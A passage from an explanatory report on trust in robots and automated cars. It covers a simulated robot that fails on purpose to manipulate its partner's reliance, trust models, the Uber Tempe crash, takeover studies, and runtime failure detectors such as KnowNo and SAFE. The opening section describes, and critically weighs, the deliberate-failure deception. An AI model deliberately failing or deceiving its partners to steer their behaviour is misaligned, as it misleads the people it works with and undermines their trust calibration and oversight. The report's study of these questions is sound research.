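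However, both scores are below the 0 that a person would score by clearing the whole table alone. A robot that left only the glass to its partner could score as much as 2.9, with 0.3 for each bottle and 2 for the can. The simulated robot couldn't do this because it had to reach for every object in turn, so it used deliberate failure to get the person to take the glass.

This work did not test the tactic on people. The prediction depends on bottle failures making people warier of the robot handling the glass, an assumption built into the single trust score. Earlier errors changed people's later behaviour with the expressive Pepper, but apparently not with the evacuation robot.

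One objection is that a robot that fails on purpose deceives its partner. In its defence, the deception leads people to do what they would do if they knew the truth about the glass. Telling them the truth might be less convincing than letting them see a failure. In the cat-feeding experiment, participants learned mostly from their own experience and largely ignored other information, and the drone adviser's warning that it could be wrong did not stop people from abandoning correct answers.

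But the failure also leads the person to believe, falsely, that the robot can't handle bottles. Trust calibration applies to a given task, so the tactic corrects overtrust with the glass by creating undertrust with the bottles. It also works only while people believe the failures are real. Chen and colleagues assume that people judge the robot mainly by its ability and do not expect it to deceive them. A partner who discovered the trick would have to wonder whether each later failure was real, and might doubt that the robot's successes were evidence of its intentions. Dropping a water bottle is harmless, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes near people should not make deliberate mistakes.

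The robot could get the same result without failing on purpose. Chen and colleagues point out that human teammates can tell each other what to expect, while their robot arm cannot speak. But it could use a screen or a warning light to tell the person to take the glass. It could also state its chance of success just before it moves, as robots that signal uncertainty do. That would be more specific than the drone adviser's general warning, and it would arrive when the person has to decide. If people need to see a failure to believe it, the robot could make an honest attempt with a plastic wine glass. These options all depend on knowing how often the robot will fail, but so does failing on purpose. The case for the deception is therefore weak unless the robot has no other way to communicate or people have ignored its warnings.

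Designers can also make limits on trust part of the task. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does this for an automated car and tests the approach with 21 people in a driving simulator. In the paper's example, the car must visit three intersections in order without the driver's trust falling below 2 on the seven-point scale. At the last intersection, the probability that trust is 6 or 7 must be at least a half. The car can influence trust through its choice of route, which determines whether the driver sees it deal with a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. These limits are easier to inspect than tactics that emerge from a reward function. But requiring high trust at the end of the trip calibrates trust only if the car drives well enough to justify it.

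### Estimating trust without asking

All of this depends on estimating trust accurately, and researchers have not settled on a way to do it. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed a mathematical trust model and tested it in an experiment. About half the models estimate how much a person trusts a robot. Most of the others estimate how much a robot should trust a person or another robot, and ten cover both directions. Of the 101 models, 55 were tested only in computer simulation.

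More than half of the papers calculate trust with a formula that has no randomness, often a weighted sum of factors such as the robot's success rate and the previous level of trust. Chen and colleagues' model belongs to the next largest group, which treats trust as uncertain. Some others in that group represent trust as a beta distribution, which in its simplest form requires only a count of successes and failures. If a person starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, trust is the share of successes, or 50%. One real success raises this to 67%, but the tenth success in a row raises it only from 91% to 92%. Early events therefore count for more, as they did with the table-clearing robot. In Chen and colleagues' formula, however, a success at a given level of trust has the same average effect whether it comes first or last.

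Nobody can yet say which kind of model works best, and Vinanzi and colleagues found no agreement on how to evaluate them. When the robot is the one being trusted, researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, some after every step and others only at the end. They mostly compare their robot with a version of it that ignores trust, and only two of the 101 papers compared their method with others from the literature.

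Questionnaires interrupt work, so some researchers try to estimate trust from behaviour. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured coarse salt, standing in for hazardous chemicals, into it. The arm varied its speed, its distance from the person and the height at which it poured. After every cycle except the first, participants said whether they preferred the latest movement or their previous favourite, which produced 210 comparisons. Lifting the beaker released a button, which measured how quickly they reacted. A motion-tracking system recorded where their heads pointed, how far they moved and how well their hand speed matched the robot's.

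A combination of three classifiers used these measurements and the robot's own motion to predict the preferred movement with 84.07% accuracy. That figure is probably optimistic. Campagna and colleagues added 630 synthetic samples and gave each the majority label of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe this step before they describe splitting the data into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, part of the accuracy came from reproducing copied labels. The paper also doesn't report a test on people whose data wasn't used in training.

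The classifiers may work less well on new people because the same behaviour can mean opposite things in different people. One participant focused more on the task when the robot moved in a way they preferred, while another focused less. The labels also differ from trust as this report defines it, which Campagna and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that preferences do not measure absolute trust. A person can prefer a slow pour to a fast one and still distrust both. The classifiers also did not predict whether anyone would stop the robot.

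A robot that reads trust from people's movements also has to monitor those people continuously. Vinanzi and colleagues argue that people should know when a robot is doing this, and that designers should make its assessments explainable and open to challenge, especially if those assessments affect when the robot intervenes.

In Heron and Lau's pilot study, people gave an encouraging robot higher trust scores but did not clearly perform better with it. Twenty-nine people solved puzzles with a small social robot that ran the whole conversation itself. It offered some people encouragement and help when they seemed stuck, and mostly just answered questions for the others. The main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed. Among the remaining 24 people, the encouraging robot averaged 67 out of 100 on one trust scale and 77 on another, compared with 39 and 59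 for the plain version. People's accuracy was 66% with the encouraging robot and 60% with the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With all 29 people included, the estimated effect on trust fell to about 7 points on each scale, and the range of plausible values included zero. Leaving out the failed conversations may have made the encouraging robot look more effective than it was, since its manner could have affected whether a conversation failed. The argument for leaving them out is that people could hardly respond to encouragement from a robot that didn't understand them.

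The pilot could also have measured reliance by counting requests for help in the second puzzle, where participants could work alone or ask the robot. Heron and Lau report only the total number of exchanges over the whole session, which was 33 for the encouraging robot and 34 for the plain one. This total is a crude measure of reliance, because the first puzzle required people to talk to the robot and a talkative robot may prompt replies.

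Chen and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether trust scores predict reliance, because they recorded both at every step. People with higher scores intervened less, especially with the wine glass, but even people with low trust let the robot take bottles. A trust questionnaire can therefore predict reliance well for one object and badly for another.

The trust score also added little to predictions of whether a partner would step in, beyond what could be predicted from the object the robot was reaching for. Chen and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one in which people have a fixed confidence in the robot for each object, whatever it has done so far. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37 and the simpler one −156.40 (higher is better). The model with trust needs at least three more parameters, and the Akaike criterion, a common rule of thumb, requires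 an improvement of one unit for each. If the researchers calculated these figures on the data they used for fitting, the gain of 3.03 barely justifies the added complexity.

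## The 2018 Tempe crash and what takeover experiments found

People in the table-clearing experiments could see which object the robot was reaching for and had time to decide whether to stop it. The supervisor of an automated car may have only a few seconds to decide, after many uneventful minutes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from video and data that the car recorded.

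### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own computers, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, lit street.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Operator looks down |
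| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
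| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 1 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but a car should avoid bicycles and unknown objects too. The bigger problem was that the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It relied instead on how each type of object usually moves, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. These predictions placed her outside the car's path until a second and a half before impact.

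The software then delayed braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car braked up to these limits if that would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

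The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, braking from that moment under Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the braking had to build up slowly. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the estimated impact speed is about 23 mph.

People should expect a learned component to make errors such as changing its classification of an object. But explicit design rules discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed the braking, and engineers could have read and questioned those rules before the crash.

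The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this is a generous estimate of how far away the operator could have seen Herzberg, but nothing blocked the operator's view from the moment the radar first detected her.

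### Uber's decisions and the court case

Uber had removed two other protections. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, also replicated the crash with a dummy on a closed course. A standard XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

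The other protection was a second operator. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside them to notice if they stopped watching.

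A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed its video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In less than a year, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Because supervisors checked so rarely, they probably missed others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the video of the operator in the crash, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award.

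Video from the night of the crash shows the backup driver looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed on its next lap. Streaming records show her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

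Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The criminal case therefore covered only part of what the investigators thought had gone wrong.

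### Why watching a reliable car is hard

Vasquez seems to have chosen to look at a phone, so the crash is weak evidence of how well someone can watch a car when they are trying to. Experiments are better evidence. Bainbridge described a loss of attention that psychologists call the vigilance decrement and have studied since Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road* reports that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off.

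Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the same thing happens when people monitor the road from a simulated automated car. By the end of the drive, participants spotted 30% fewer hazards than at the start and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In a follow-up, 60 drivers spent 40 minutes looking for hazards the automation might miss, such as vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections. Electronics360 reports that their accuracy fell by 7% to 21%. People may be less careful in a simulator than on a road because nobody can get hurt. But these drivers knew their task was to find hazards, and hazards are usually much rarer on real roads than in a 40-minute experiment.

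Experience can also lead people to believe that watching is unnecessary. Suppose a car needs help once in every 100 hours of driving. If its operator looks away for five seconds, the chance that the car will start to need help in that time is about 1 in 72,000. Nearly every glance away is harmless, so looking away soon feels safe. But an operator who looks away a third of the time will miss the start of about a third of the failures. If the car improves and needs help only once in 1,000 hours, the operator will see even less reason to watch. Research that the NTSB cites also finds that people are worse at detecting failures when an automatic system rarely fails.

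The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Fatigue from that evening's drive can't explain it, because the show started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Her uneventful earlier laps may explain it better, though some people would break a rule against phone use in any car.

Uber later addressed both problems. It brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor.

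### Asking the driver to take over

Another approach is to let drivers look away and call them back when the car needs them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here:

- At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and intervene without being asked.
- At Level 3, the car watches the road, and the driver may do something else but must take over when it asks.
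- At Level 4, the car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions. Driverless taxis with remote helpers are an example.

Uber intended its car to reach Level 4, but the operator's job during testing was much like that of a Level 2 driver.

To take over, a driver has to notice the request, look at the road, understand the situation, choose a response, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act. Researchers sometimes time the first glance or the moment when hands reach the wheel, but the most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. Many experiments count turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10% as an intervention, so the measured time can end before the driver has done anything useful.

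*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry.

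To see what made people slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
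| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a phone seems to matter more than looking at a screen, probably because the driver has to put it down before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that a mounted display would be safer. They found no consistent effect of age.

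Practice made drivers one second faster, so many experiments probably overstate how quickly drivers would respond in daily use. Most of the studies tested people repeatedly, while the owner of a reliable car might go months without a request to take over. Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash, and studies left out people who never responded.

At 130 km/h, a common motorway speed in Europe, a car covers about 36 metres every second. The distances add up quickly:

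| Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| Mean takeover time, 2.72 s | 98 m |
| The same plus the delay from a handheld device, 4.05 s | 146 m |
| 7 s | 253 m |
| 10 s | 361 m |
| Slowest average, 19.79 s | 715 m |

The 7- and 10-second figures come from two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds is adequate.

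Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers given little time to take over reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously. Drivers given more time took over later but did it better, because they could check their mirrors and assess the traffic first. A short takeover time is therefore a poor design target. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable steering after resuming control. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

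No car can give 10 seconds' warning of a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, it would have to recognize a stationary object from 361 metres away, but the long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, which is five seconds of driving at that speed. Takeover requests therefore work best for things a car can foresee, such as a motorway exit, and the car has to deal with sudden obstacles itself.

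### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 takes this approach. It covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads, in the countries that apply it. The regulation took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. The car must keep driving while it waits for a response, and must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If nobody responds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car has a severe fault, and should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s².

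At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops about 520 metres and 19 seconds after the demand. For a planned event such as an exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or take evasive action without waiting for the driver. Uber's software instead withheld braking to give the operator time to act.

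The car also has to check that the driver is available, meaning in the seat, belted and showing signs of being awake, such as blinking or deliberate movement. It doesn't have to check that the driver is watching the road. This is sensible for Level 3, but the driver may know nothing about the traffic when the demand comes. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops, possibly in a motorway lane, where other vehicles may hit it.

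### Supervised cars and Level 3 cars since then

Most cars that can steer themselves still need constant supervision. The best known in the United States are Teslas with Autopilot or its more capable successor, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In December 2023, after federal regulators investigated Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's checks on driver attention. Four months later, the regulators opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough. In October 2025 they opened a separate inquiry, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

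Unlike the criminal case in Tempe, a civil case in Miami divided the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and his Tesla went through a T-junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The verdict suggests that a warning to stay attentive may not fully protect a manufacturer if its system makes inattention easy.

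Cameras that track the driver's eyes check attention more directly than sensors that detect hands on the wheel, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to warn distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come once the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the impact, leaving Vasquez very little time to look up, understand the situation and brake. But it would also have sounded when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap. Repeated warnings might have changed her behaviour, especially if they also went to a supervisor.

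Level 3 cars, which let the driver look away from the road, remain rare. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada, but left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026. BMW introduced a Level 3 system for its 7 Series in 2024, and press reports in early 2026 indicated that it was dropping the option. These systems suffered from weak demand and high costs, and they worked only on certain roads and at limited speeds. Mercedes shifted its focus to a Level 2 system, which also works in cities but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

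## Robots that ask for help when they are uncertain

A Level 3 car can ask its driver to take over before a motorway exit because engineers know in advance that the car can't handle the exit. Nobody can list all the situations in which a learned robot will fail, so the robot has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. If it could do this well, people could just answer its requests for help instead of watching it all the time.

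### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the founding example, KnowNo, a method for robots that use a large language model to plan. Suppose someone tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, giving each letter a probability. Comparing letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because a longer sentence tends to get a lower probability whatever its content.

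The robot can't take these probabilities at face value, since language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that decides which options to keep by checking the model against past cases with known answers:

1. Engineers collect n calibration cases, each with a situation, an instruction and the correct option.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
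3. They choose an error allowance ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 99 calibration cases and an error allowance of 15%, the threshold is the 85th smallest score, because 100 × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

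This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100. Its score therefore has an 85% chance of being no higher than the 85th smallest calibration score. When it is, the correct option had a probability of at least 0.28, so the robot kept it.

The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor. A poor model produces high scores in calibration, which lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so the robot asks more questions. A robot that asked about everything would also satisfy the guarantee.

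A strict error allowance requires many calibration cases. With n cases, the smallest usable allowance is 1/(n + 1), so a robot that may be wrong only once in 1,000 tasks needs at least 999 cases. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 cases for a multi-step task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 85% is an average over new cases, so it doesn't apply to each case. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear and 20% are ambiguous. A robot that keeps the correct option for 93.75% of the clear ones and only 50% of the ambiguous ones still averages 85%. Its owner would be wrong to expect 85% reliability on an ambiguous instruction.

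The 85% is also an average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With 99 cases in the set, one robot's true rate typically differs from 85% by three or four percentage points, and an unlucky set could leave it below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target rate would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If engineers calibrate a robot with one family's belongings and way of speaking, the guarantee doesn't apply to another family.

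The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly. If the robot asks for help on two thirds of its tasks and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, the success rate can fall by almost seven percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen step.

Tasks with several steps need a different score. If a robot has an independent 85% chance of getting each step right, it completes only 61% of three-step tasks. KnowNo therefore scores a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the entire task.

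### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One was an arm that sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets. The model's instructions included only some of these preferences. The other robot moved around an office kitchen, putting things away or throwing them out. Some of its instructions, like the one about the bowl, could be dangerous if misread. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a set total. They tuned this rule to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo.

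| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met the targets of 75% for food sorting and 85% for the kitchen. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

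KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but still in about 67 of every 100 kitchen tasks. It produced about 25 more correct plans per 100 tasks than a robot that never asked, so more than half of its requests made no difference to whether the plan was correct.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the robots used PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. When the researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the kitchen plans, it was biased towards answers labelled D and E. KnowNo compensated by asking for help 86% of the time and still produced correct plans in 87% of cases. A current model should need much less help when the answer is in the scene, but it can't work out which side of the bowl someone wants the block on if they haven't said.

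### Detecting failure during movement

Before the robot moves, KnowNo uses a short list of options to decide whether to ask for help. A VLA outputs a stream of small movements instead of a list of options, and a gripper may drift off target over several seconds without any single movement being clearly wrong. Researchers therefore build runtime failure detectors, which compute a failure score at each moment and raise an alarm when the score gets too high.

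*SAFE* (2025) compares several ways to compute the score. One is for VLAs that output movements as tokens, like the word fragments in a language model, and checks how probable the chosen tokens were. Another samples ten possible movements from the same model and measures how much they differ. A third compares consecutive plans where they overlap in time, since a policy whose plans keep changing may be failing.

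The paper's own detector, also called SAFE, uses the VLA's internal features, a long list of numbers that the model computes just before it produces a movement. In one simulated test, the features from failing runs clustered together even when the tasks differed. The researchers trained a small network to recognize such patterns, using runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark when each failure began.

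They tested the methods on three VLAs in simulation and one on a real arm, which did 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. They kept some tasks for testing only, and the table gives the best result for each kind of detector on those tasks. Each number is the percent chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50.

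| What the detector uses | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 62 | 54 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 71 | not tested |
| Disagreement between consecutive plans | 74 | 38 |
| Distance of internal features from those in past runs | 74 | 60 |
| SAFE's trained network | 78 | 64 |

The averages for tokens and consecutive plans cover fewer models because some VLAs don't produce the necessary output. The researchers didn't try drawing ten samples on the real arm because sampling slows the robot down. Sampling made one model take 2.2 times as long to choose a movement, while SAFE's network added less than a millisecond. SAFE's lead on real tasks is uncertain because its score varied by about six points depending on which tasks the researchers held out.

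A score of 64 is poor. If failure scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score that raises false alarms in 15% of successful runs catches only about 30% of failures. A detector that scores 78 catches about half. SAFE scored 87 on real tasks it had seen in training, which corresponds to catching about 70%. The detector is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where VLAs also fail more often.

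### Setting the alarm

At every step, SAFE's network adds a value between 0 and 1 to its failure score, so the score keeps rising even when the robot is doing well. A score of 6 might be a sign of failure after 10 steps but normal after 60. The alarm threshold therefore changes over time, and at each step it equals the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin. Conformal prediction makes the margin wide enough that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 85%, should stay below the threshold from start to finish.

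SAFE's threshold limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures, whereas KnowNo's guarantee limits how often the robot goes wrong.

SAFE stayed within the chosen limit on false alarms in only two of five tests. In the other three, including the one on the real arm, it exceeded the limit because the unseen tasks produced different scores from the calibration tasks. None of the competing methods stayed within the limit consistently either.

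Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *SAFECAST*. They changed the robot's surroundings or instructions, for example by adding a toy to the table or rewording a request, and ran the VLA again. They used these extra runs to train SAFE's network, to set its threshold, or both. All of this happens beforehand, so the robot doesn't have to test altered inputs while it works.

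They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. A perfect detector scores 1. The results are averages over a range of alarm thresholds:

| Model and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
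| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, but with π0 on the real arm, its F1 score was lower than that of a detector that raises an alarm in every run. That comparison is a little unfair, because about 58% of those runs failed and constant alarms score well on F1 when failures are common. Even so, this detector is not reliable enough to supervise that robot. The researchers also had little real-arm data, and trained the π0 detector on only 76 real runs, including the extra ones.

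Adding more variety didn't reliably help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied the lighting and tabletop and used passive or negative wording, the detectors generally did worse than with only distracting objects and simple rewording. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and that performance may drop under changes they didn't include.

### Learning when to ask

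In SAFE's tests, token probabilities were a weak sign of failure. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, got better results by tracking how uncertainty changes from token to token instead of reducing it to one number. They trained a small network on four measures of uncertainty for each token to decide, at every step (a short sequence of movements), whether the robot should ask for help.

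The researchers ran π0-FAST on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, where it lifted a carrot or an eggplant, put corn in a pot and put the pot in a sink. They trained one version of the network on "strong" labels, for which a person judged whether each step made progress, and the other on "weak" labels, which recorded only whether the whole run succeeded. They also tested conformal prediction with a single uncertainty score per step.

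| | Strong labels | Weak labels | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needing help that it caught | 78% | 19% | 82% |
| Requests that were justified | 80% | 85% | 32% |
| Correct decisions overall | 89% | 76% | 48% |

These figures come from 160 runs under familiar conditions and are measured against the person's judgements. They imply that about 28% of steps needed help, so a robot that never asked would have been right about 72% of the time. The version with weak labels was right hardly more often than that. Conformal prediction caught the most steps that needed help, but it asked for help at about 69% of all steps, which would leave the person doing much of the work.

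Karli and colleagues also found that the version with strong labels averaged 0.7 requests per successful run and 7.1 per failed run, compared with 0.1 and 1.6 for the version with weak labels. In practice, the first request would stop the robot, so later requests matter less than these averages suggest.

Strong labels take a lot of work and are subjective, because someone has to go through every run and decide which steps were useful. However, the network may not need new labels for every robot, since versions trained on the real arm still worked fairly well on simulated tasks with a differently trained copy of π0-FAST.

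### Ambiguity and incapacity

An alarm alerts a person to a problem but doesn't show them what to do about it. Suppose a robot hesitates after someone asks it to put a mug away. If the instruction is ambiguous because there are two cupboards, the owner can simply say which one to use. But if the robot lacks the skill to grip that mug, somebody has to move the mug or show the robot how.

KnowNo handles only ambiguity, because it assumes the robot can carry out any step it chooses. SAFE and INSIGHT can detect a lack of skill, but they raise the same alarm whatever the cause. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) try to distinguish ambiguity from a lack of skill.

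Their robot samples several courses of action from its policy. A world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the cameras will see, works out where each course would lead. A vision-language model then describes each predicted outcome in words, such as a block ending up in the back right hole. The same model chooses the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction decides which answers to keep:

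- If one course of action is left, the robot carries it out.
- If more than one answer is left, the robot asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and later trains on the correction.

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over the same approach without calibration. They also report that their robot improved over successive rounds of use with less human effort than earlier methods, in which either the person or the robot decided when to intervene. Reducing that effort matters because a correction can take minutes, while a spoken answer takes seconds.

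The rule can still lead to the wrong response. If the robot keeps both "put the block in the left hole" and "none of the above", it asks a question, even though it may be unable to insert the block in any hole. The method also depends on the world model being accurate. If the model predicts a firm grip on a mug that will slip, the descriptions will all sound fine and the robot will go ahead.

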